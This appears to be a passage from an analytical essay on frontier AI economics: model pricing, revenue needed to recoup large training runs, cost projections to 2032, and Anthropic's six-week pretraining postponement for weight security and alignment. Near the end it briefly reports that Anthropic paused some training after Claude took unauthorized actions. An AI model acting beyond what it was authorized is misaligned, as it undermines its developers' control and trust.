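| Opus 5.5 (2026) | $4 | $20 | 6 cents |

GPT-4.5 cost customers about 26 times as much per request as GPT-4o, yet it was worse at coding than cheaper models. Fable 5.1 costs 2.5 times as much as Opus 5.5, but its buyers get both a larger base model and the intensive RL that GPT-4.5 lacked.

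Neither company publishes sales by model, so it is hard to tell how many customers choose the more expensive one. The forum users who missed GPT-4.5 show that some people will pay a lot for a quality that benchmarks don't capture, but people who post about a withdrawn product aren't typical customers. OpenAI evidently sees demand for a cheaper model even for difficult work. In September 2026 it released GPT-6.1 Sol for complex coding and professional tasks at a lower cost than GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). Sol's input price is $2 per million tokens, the same as GPT-4.1's.

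A large model can pay for itself without winning most customers. Anthropic would need about $280 million of extra revenue a month to recover the cost of the step to 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months at a 50% margin. A customer who moves from Opus to Fable and uses the same number of tokens pays 2.5 times as much, an increase of 1.5 times the old bill. Anthropic would therefore get the extra revenue if customers who now spend a total of $187 million a month on Opus moved to Fable. That spending is about 3% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If customers used half as many tokens after moving, their bills would rise by only a quarter, and the customers who moved would need to have been spending six times as much in total.

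### Is money the limit?

Anthropic can afford its next large run. Nesov guesses that the run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which implies a cost of about $2.1 billion at $2 per H100-hour. That is 12% of one quarter's revenue and about a third of the cash the business generated in the first nine months of 2026. Broadcom is backing a chip deal for the company worth $63 billion, as much as 30 such runs. For MiniMax, the same run would cost nearly seven times everything it spent in the first nine months of 2025. Few companies can afford a run of this size, and for those that can, other limits often matter more. OpenAI didn't have a big enough cluster for GPT-4.5, or the time, experiments and training tasks to give a model of that size the later training that GPT-5 received.

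If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would rise from close to $40 billion a year to $640 billion in two years. To keep compute at its present 58% of revenue, the company would then need annual revenue of about $1.1 trillion. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it 4.7-fold over a year and is only just fast enough to keep up. If revenue growth slows further, Anthropic will have to slow the growth of its spending or rely more on investors and lenders.

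The largest training runs could also become too expensive for companies to afford. This projection starts from $2.1 billion in January 2027 and uses Epoch AI's lowest and highest growth rates for the cost of such runs.

| January | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2028 | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| 2029 | $12 billion | $26 billion |
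| 2030 | $29 billion | $90 billion |
| 2031 | $70 billion | $315 billion |
| 2032 | $167 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The difference between the two growth rates matters little over one year but becomes nearly sevenfold after five. Forecasts of runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars therefore depend almost entirely on the chosen rate and how long it lasts. They also depend on companies wanting such runs, and companies may not if Kaplan is right that 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to stay at the frontier.

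### The run Anthropic postponed

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026, but Dario Amodei announced a postponement in an essay at the end of that month. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay, which gives the delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January". The main purpose is to improve security for the model's weights, the parameters that a thief could copy, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision. He considers six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

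He gives neither the run's price nor its expected loss as a reason for the delay, but waiting may not cost Anthropic much. If methods and chips keep improving as they have, reaching the same loss will cost about 15% less in six weeks, saving roughly $320 million on a $2.1 billion run. That would cover the lost gross profit unless the new model would have added more than about $230 million a month.

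A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the delay on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter pointed to Anthropic's other sacrifices. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to work that includes alignment. Those people would be hard to spare if the delay were only a normal gap between runs.

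The delay was also the second such interruption in a few months. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. That pause followed unauthorized actions by Claude, while Amodei presents the new delay as a precaution.

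In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to include limits on how fast development proceeds. Under such a law, a company with the money, the chips and a reliable loss forecast might still have to wait before starting its next large run.
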